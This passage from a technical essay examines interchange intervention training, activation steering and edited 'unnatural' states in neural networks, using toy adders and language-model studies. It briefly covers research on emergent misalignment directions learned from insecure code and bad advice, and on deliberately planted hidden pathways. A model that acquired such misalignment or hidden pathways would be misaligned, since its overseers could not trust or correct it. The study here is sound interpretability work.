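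An edit counted as successful if it moved the base question's answer to the source's position, written in the base question's own labels. Across three ways of fitting the carrier, including DAS, edits succeeded 92.4% to 95.8% of the time when only the source used digits and 45.3% to 49.3% of the time when the base did, so the asymmetry doesn't come from one fitting method.

These rates understate the gap, because the network scores about 33% without the edit. In one of the three types of test pair, the right option has the same position in both questions, so the unedited answer is already correct. Above this baseline, the edit achieved about 89% to 94% of the possible improvement with letter-labelled bases, but 20% to 25% with digit-labelled ones.

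Fitting the carrier on letters alone is an incomplete explanation for the failure, as a control in the appendix of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shows. The control copied the model's whole state at that token and layer instead of just the carrier. This succeeded on 100.0% of pairs with lowercase letters in both questions, but on only 49.3% of pairs with digits in both. Choosing 16 better dimensions may therefore not be enough, because even copying the whole state at that location often failed to change the answer.

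The researchers conclude that digit-labelled questions don't rely on the carrier alone. The model may read the position from other tokens, or settle on an answer in a different layer. If so, the mistake was to assume that intervening in a place that works for letters would also work for digits. This would still be narrow fitting, but it would affect where to intervene as well as which direction to copy.

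Unnatural states are a less likely explanation for the failure with digits. Copying a whole state from one text into another almost always gives a combination that no text can produce, yet it worked every time with lowercase letters, so this can't be the whole reason it failed with digits. The edited states could still have been farther from natural ones with digits, but the researchers did not measure this.

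### Telling the two causes apart

One way to isolate narrow fitting is to keep the operation the same and change only the data behind it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then extracted a misalignment direction from each. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made it significantly more misaligned.

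The misalignment directions from advice and from code were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. A researcher who tested only kinds of advice could therefore conclude that there is one general direction for misalignment, and an edit based on that direction would fail on a model that had learned from code. The format of the data seems to be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

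This is the best evidence here that narrow fitting is a separate cause, but Li and colleagues' comparison does not control for how far removing each direction moves the model's states. That distance can differ between directions.

Another approach is to change the direction of the disturbance while keeping its size about the same. Grant and colleagues' random vector does this fairly well. The evil vector raised the model's average loss on the training responses from 3.703 to 3.968, and the random vector raised it to 3.938, so both disturbed its predictions about equally, but only the evil vector protected the model. This shows that preventative steering does not succeed merely by putting the model in unusual states. The comparison is less informative about why the method fails for other traits.

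Varying the strength of an edit can help explain why it fails, because a stronger vector moves the state farther while the data behind the vector stays the same. If an edit works at low strength but breaks the model at high strength, unnatural states are a more likely cause than the data. In Nadaf's experiments, adding the persona subspace to an untouched model raised misalignment step by step to 45.4% while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent, but coherence collapsed at higher strengths. Coherence also fell, to 40% at the greatest strength, when Tang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from hallucination at run time.

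If an edit does little at any strength, that suggests instead that its direction is wrong. Grant and colleagues' sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4 even at two and a half times the usual strength, although the evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy. This distinction can't be drawn from the studies that report only how often steering succeeds on new inputs, or from the main results for concept ablation. Testing different strengths is also imperfect, because a hidden pathway can respond to a weak edit, as Liu and Chen found when they deliberately planted such pathways.

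## How can the risk be measured and reduced?

A researcher can check a network trained by IIT in stages, starting with the swapped states and ending with new inputs. Each check catches failures the others miss.

### Matching each swap with a real input

The causal model gives the values the variables should have after a swap, so the researcher can look for a real input with the same values. In the network for "and", copying V₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) should make both variables true, as they are for the real input (1, 1). The swap produces (0.45, 0.50) and the real input produces (0.50, 0.55), so each unit is 0.05 too low after the swap. After the training step that raised IIA to 100%, each unit is still exactly 0.05 too low.

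All 32 swaps in that network have a matching input in this sense, but 24 of them produce unreachable states. A real input with the right values only provides a state to compare the swapped state with.

The comparison is more informative for the adder with two routes, which uses a shortcut on ordinary inputs and the intended variables only after a swap. In all of its training inputs, the third digit repeats the first. Copying S₁ from (4, 5, 4) into (1, 2, 1) should give S₁ = 9 and w = 1, the same values that the training input (1, 8, 1) has.

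| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Shortcut unit | Intended unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the swap | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Real input (1, 8, 1) | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The outputs agree, so a test of IIA finds nothing wrong. But h₂ and h₄ differ, because both still hold values from the base.

Of the 10,000 swaps of S₁ between training inputs, 6,700 have a match among the training inputs. An example of an unmatched swap is copying S₁ from (9, 9, 9) into (1, 2, 1), which requires S₁ = 18 and w = 1. The only input with those values is (9, 9, 1), which is not in the training set. A researcher could train on the matched swaps alone, but only the unmatched swaps supply new combinations of values, and on MNIST-PVR the network failed the test without such combinations.

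In a language model, many texts can share the same values and differ in everything else, so the researcher has to choose which of them to compare. The researcher also shouldn't expect an exact match, because Mishra and colleagues' result for steered states probably extends to many swaps. The researcher therefore has to measure distances and set a standard for what counts as large.

### Divergence and silent units

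The distance between two samples of natural states supplies that standard, but the choice of measure also matters. Distance to the nearest sampled state was larger for a rare natural state of the three-digit adder, (18, 27, 9), than for the unreachable state (9, 6, 3). Grant and colleagues report other measures, including local PCA distance, which avoids this mistake. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to fit a flat surface to neighboring natural states and measures how far the new state lies from that surface. The adder's natural states all lie on the plane h₂ = h₁ + h₃, so the rare state's distance is 0 and the unreachable state's is about 3.5.

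In the network for "and", however, the same measure detects none of the 12 unreachable states. The four natural states spread out in both available directions, so the fitted surface is the whole plane and every state has a distance of 0. No single measure is enough, and a low value on one of them is weak evidence that a state is natural.

Even a correct measure of distance doesn't show what later layers do with the state. To find out, researchers can record which units are active on natural states and look for others that become active only after an intervention. In the table above, the intended unit is 0 on the real input and on every training input, but 10 after the swap. This check therefore detects the two-route network without any new inputs.

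The check is easy with ReLU units, which are often exactly 0. With smoother activation functions, the researcher has to compare each unit with its normal range instead. Liu and Chen found that this test misses most states that are unnatural only as a combination.

Grant and colleagues also give a procedure for judging whether a particular divergence is harmless:

1. Take natural states of the class that the intervention is meant to produce, and keep those nearest to the intervened state.
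2. Fit a flat surface to them and find the point on it closest to the intervened state.
3. Subtract that point from the intervened state to get the divergence as a vector.
4. Add this vector to many natural states, and call it harmless if the output hardly changes.

In the adder that outputs h₁ + h₃, the swapped state (9, 6, 3) has the intended output, 12, as its class. The closest point on the surface for that class is (9, 12, 3), so the divergence is (0, −6, 0). Adding this divergence to any state leaves the output unchanged, so the procedure correctly classifies it as harmless.

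If the researcher used all natural states instead of those for 12, the closest point would be (7, 8, 1) and the divergence (2, −2, 2). Adding this vector raises every output by 4, so the procedure would classify the same swap in the same network as harmful. The procedure depends on choosing the right natural states, and Grant and colleagues warn that it only approximates harmlessness, especially when a change has an effect only in other contexts.

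### Inputs on which the shortcut fails

A network can pass all of these checks and still use a shortcut. Suppose an adder has only two hidden neurons, x + y and x, and outputs their sum. The researcher aligns S₁ with the first neuron and w, the third digit, with the second. On training inputs whose third digit repeats the first, every swap of either variable gives the counterfactual label. Copying S₁ from (4, 5, 4) into (1, 2, 1) gives the state (9, 1), which the real input (1, 8, 1) also produces. The divergence is 0 for every swap with a matching real input, and no dormant hidden unit becomes active.

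But the network never reads the third digit, so it outputs 4 for (1, 2, 5), where the right answer is 8. The error comes from training inputs that were too narrow to distinguish the first digit from the third, not from the swapped states.

Only new inputs on which the shortcut and the intended variable give different answers can reveal whether a network uses the shortcut. The unmatched swaps are a convenient source of such inputs. For example, the input (9, 9, 1), which the researcher could not find among the training examples, should give 19, but the shortcut gives 27. Both the two-neuron network and the two-route network fail on it.

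The size of the test determines how rare a failure it can detect. A network that fails on 1% of these inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones, so 300 correct answers make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. This applies only to the kind of input tested. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut, or at least to know which combinations of values the training data lacked.

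Swaps also need to be tested in varied contexts, because some changes stay dormant until the context is different, as in the ReLU circuit with a third class. For a language model, the researcher could repeat the same swaps under different system prompts, question formats and label styles. This can reveal dormant changes, but finding none does not rule them out.

### The counterfactual latent loss

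The state recorded from a matching real input can also serve as a training target. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced this method as the counterfactual latent loss. The paper compares pairs of networks by copying parts of one network's state into the other. With a brain, researchers can often record activity but not overwrite it, so they have no output after a swap to learn from. Grant simulated this with two artificial networks, treating one as record-only, and trained the search to match a recorded state that already had the values the swap should produce. In networks trained to count objects, this worked better for copying into the record-only network than either of the two simpler methods the paper tested.

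Grant and colleagues later used the loss to reduce divergence. Their target, h_CL, is the average of several natural states whose variables have the intended values. With h_swap for the state after the swap, the loss is

L_CL = ½ ‖h_swap − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_swap, h_CL)

The first term penalizes distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. For the adder's swapped state (9, 6, 3) and the target (9, 12, 3), the squared distance is 36 and the cosine is about 0.94, so the loss is 18 − 0.47 = 17.53. The loss reaches its minimum, −0.5, when the two states match exactly.

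A weight ε sets how much this counts against getting the right output:

L = ε L_CL + L_DAS

In the original version, Grant weighted the first term by ε and the second by 1 − ε, and he tried ε values of 0.5, 0.89 and 0.94.

DAS cannot change the network, so it can lower the loss only by changing what it copies. In the adder, a good alignment would move h₂ together with h₁, from (3, 6, 3) to (9, 12, 3). No rotation does this for every swap, because the directions for S₁ and w, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), are not perpendicular. A more general invertible linear map can do it, and Grant and colleagues used such maps in their synthetic experiments.

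Averaging can go wrong if the inputs share an output but not the internal values that produce it. For example, the ReLU circuit assigns the average of its two natural A states to class B. Using that average as a target would pull swapped states toward the wrong answer.

### What the loss achieved

Grant and colleagues first added the loss to Boundless DAS on the price task in a 7-billion-parameter language model. At small weights, the earth mover's distance between swapped and natural states fell while IIA stayed about the same. Because prices vary continuously, the dataset rarely contained an input with the exact values a swap required, so the researchers had to generate one for each swap. This is possible for prices, but nobody could write such an input on demand for most of what people ask language models.

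Their other results come from synthetic activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. They trained a small network to sort these activations into ten classes, froze it, and fitted alignments with either the usual loss on outputs or a version of the counterfactual latent loss that covers only the directions assigned to a variable. With the usual loss, the earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.032 and IIA was 0.997. With the counterfactual latent loss, the figures were 0.007 and 0.9988. The divergence fell by more than three quarters, but IIA had almost no room to improve.

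Grant and colleagues also tested whether an alignment still works on other classes. They trained separate networks on two groups of four classes, one tightly packed and one spread out. Alignments fitted on one group and tested on the other did better with the counterfactual latent loss. Across 30 fitted alignments, divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the other group. IIA was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of divergence.

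This correlation is strong but does not yet show causation. The 30 alignments are not independent, because they came from three losses, five random seeds and two groups of classes. The choice of loss could also affect both divergence and IIA. The errors of the fitted line are strongly skewed, which suggests that a few alignments did much worse than their divergence predicted.

All these experiments fit DAS to frozen networks, and no published study seems to have added the loss to IIT, where it might help. In the two-route adder, h₂ and h₄ keep their base values during a swap of S₁, so they can match the target only if they stop depending on the second digit. h₄ could then no longer be used to detect that h₁ came from a different input.

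Because IIT trains the weights, it can also easily reduce the measured distance without fixing the problem, by shrinking the hidden values. Dividing the adder's hidden values by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 leaves every answer the same but cuts the squared distance to a hundredth. The cosine term does not change, so a researcher would have to rely on that or measure distance relative to the natural spread of the hidden values.

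Low divergence would not be conclusive in either case. Grant and colleagues say that reducing it does not guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. The pathways Liu and Chen planted often needed only a small push, and the two-neuron adder has no divergence on its matched swaps.

### Moving edited states back

A researcher can correct the state after the intervention, instead of training the intervention to stay among natural states. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to do this. Diffusion models usually generate images by gradually removing noise, but this one learned from a billion internal states of a language model. They mix the edited state half and half with random noise, then let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the unnatural details, and the model replaces them with more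 typical ones.

In tests on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using a diffusion model to correct the steered internal states made the output express more of the intended concept at the same level of fluency. This held for steering toward positive sentiment, sparse autoencoder features and character traits. Larger diffusion models helped more. So at least some of the garbled text that strong steering produces comes from unnatural states, and making those states more typical repairs it.

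The correction is approximate even for natural states. When Luo and colleagues passed unedited states of the 8-billion-parameter model through the same procedure, the language model's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Their diffusion model also takes in the state of only one token at one layer, so each corrected state may look typical even if no single text could produce the states at all positions together.

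Moving a swapped state to the nearest natural state may also change the values the swap was meant to set, a problem the steering tests could not show. In the adder, the natural state closest to (9, 6, 3) is (7, 8, 1), so the move would change S₁ from 9 to 7 and the output from 12 to 8. If IIT then trained the network on the counterfactual label 12, it would teach a wrong sum for a natural state. The correction has to keep the intended values fixed, which again requires knowing what a real input with those values looks like.

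### Placing a concept without swaps

One benefit of IIT is that it puts a variable in a known place, but other methods can do this without training on swapped states. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025; presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop) chose a direction for a concept before training and pulled the representations of labeled examples toward it.

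Their network compresses colors into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. It rescales each internal state to length 1, so that states lie on a sphere. The training loss is

L = reconstruction error + λ₁ × crowding + λ₂ × (1 − z · v)

where crowding measures how close together the states are, z is the state and v is the chosen direction for red. The last term applies only to examples labeled red, about 83 of 96,064. Every state in training comes from a real color.

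When red was anchored to the first number in the state, removing that number raised the reconstruction error for red from 0.00 to 0.28 and left the errors for cyan, lime and purple unchanged. Permanently deleting the weights for that number was less selective. It raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, the opposite color, because nothing had stopped the network from using the same number for both. A second version pushed all colors away from that number's direction early in training, then pulled red back in. Deleting the weights in that version raised the error by 0.34 for red and 0.00 for cyan. These figures come from the most selective network on the best tradeoff curve among 60, and selectivity varied considerably across the other runs of the second version.

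Interventions can still produce unnatural states after a network has been trained on natural ones. Setting the first number of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) to zero gives (0, 0.8, 0, 0), which is off the unit sphere because its length is 0.8. Deleting the weights avoids this because the network then rescales the state to (0, 1, 0, 0).

Some people object that any training on a network's internals encourages hidden computation. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work, answers that anchoring never penalizes representing the concept and only suggests where to put it. That seems right when training pulls a concept toward a chosen place, but a larger network might still keep a second copy elsewhere. The summary names this as an open question for transformers, where information can bypass the anchored layer. The researchers also have not tested many anchors at once.

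Anchoring is also a weaker tool than IIT. It fixes where the network represents red, but not what the network computes from it. The adder that ignores h₁ shows that a value can be stored in the right place without affecting the answer.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of this tells us whether the unreachable states in IIT do harm. To find out, a researcher could train three groups of networks that differ only in those states:

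- The first group trains on swaps that end in reachable states.
- The second trains on all swaps.
- The third trains on real inputs with the same values and labels, and no swaps.

All three would start from the same weights and train for the same number of updates with the same ordinary loss. The researcher would then compare their accuracy on new natural inputs where the shortcut fails.

The experiment needs a network in which some swaps change a variable and still produce nearly the same state as a real input. The network for "and" is unsuitable because the only swaps that end in reachable states copy an input's own values back into it, so the first group would learn nothing from them. MNIST-PVR is a good candidate because the researcher can paste the copied digit into the base image and run the network on the result. In a middle layer, where the network has begun to mix the four digits,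 some swaps should produce states close to the pasted image's state, and others should produce states far from it.

The groups must also be trained on the same combinations of digits equally often. Otherwise, a network trained on all swaps could do better just because its training included more combinations. The existing comparison between IIT and data augmentation has this problem. Training also changes the network, so a swap that starts close to a real state may not stay close, and the researcher would have to remeasure the distances at intervals.

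| Accuracy on new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups about equal | Unreachable states make little difference in this network |
| All swaps worse than the other two | Training on unreachable states does harm |
| All swaps better than the other two | Unreachable states provide useful training |
| Both swap groups worse than real inputs | Something else about training on swaps does harm |

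The last case would be informative because a reachable swap and its pasted image give the later layers the same state. They differ only in that the error travels back through two runs for the swap and one for the pasted image.

Each group would need several networks, because IIT and augmentation differed by only 3 percentage points on MNIST-PVR. If accuracy typically varied by 2 points between runs, about eight networks per group would give a good chance of detecting a difference that small. A fourth group could train on all swaps with the counterfactual latent loss, to test whether lower divergence improves accuracy on real inputs.

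The same design would suit the grid task, where networks trained by IIT failed on almost every target to the south-west. If training on real south-west routes fixed the problem and training on swaps with the same labels did not, the swapped states would be the likely cause.
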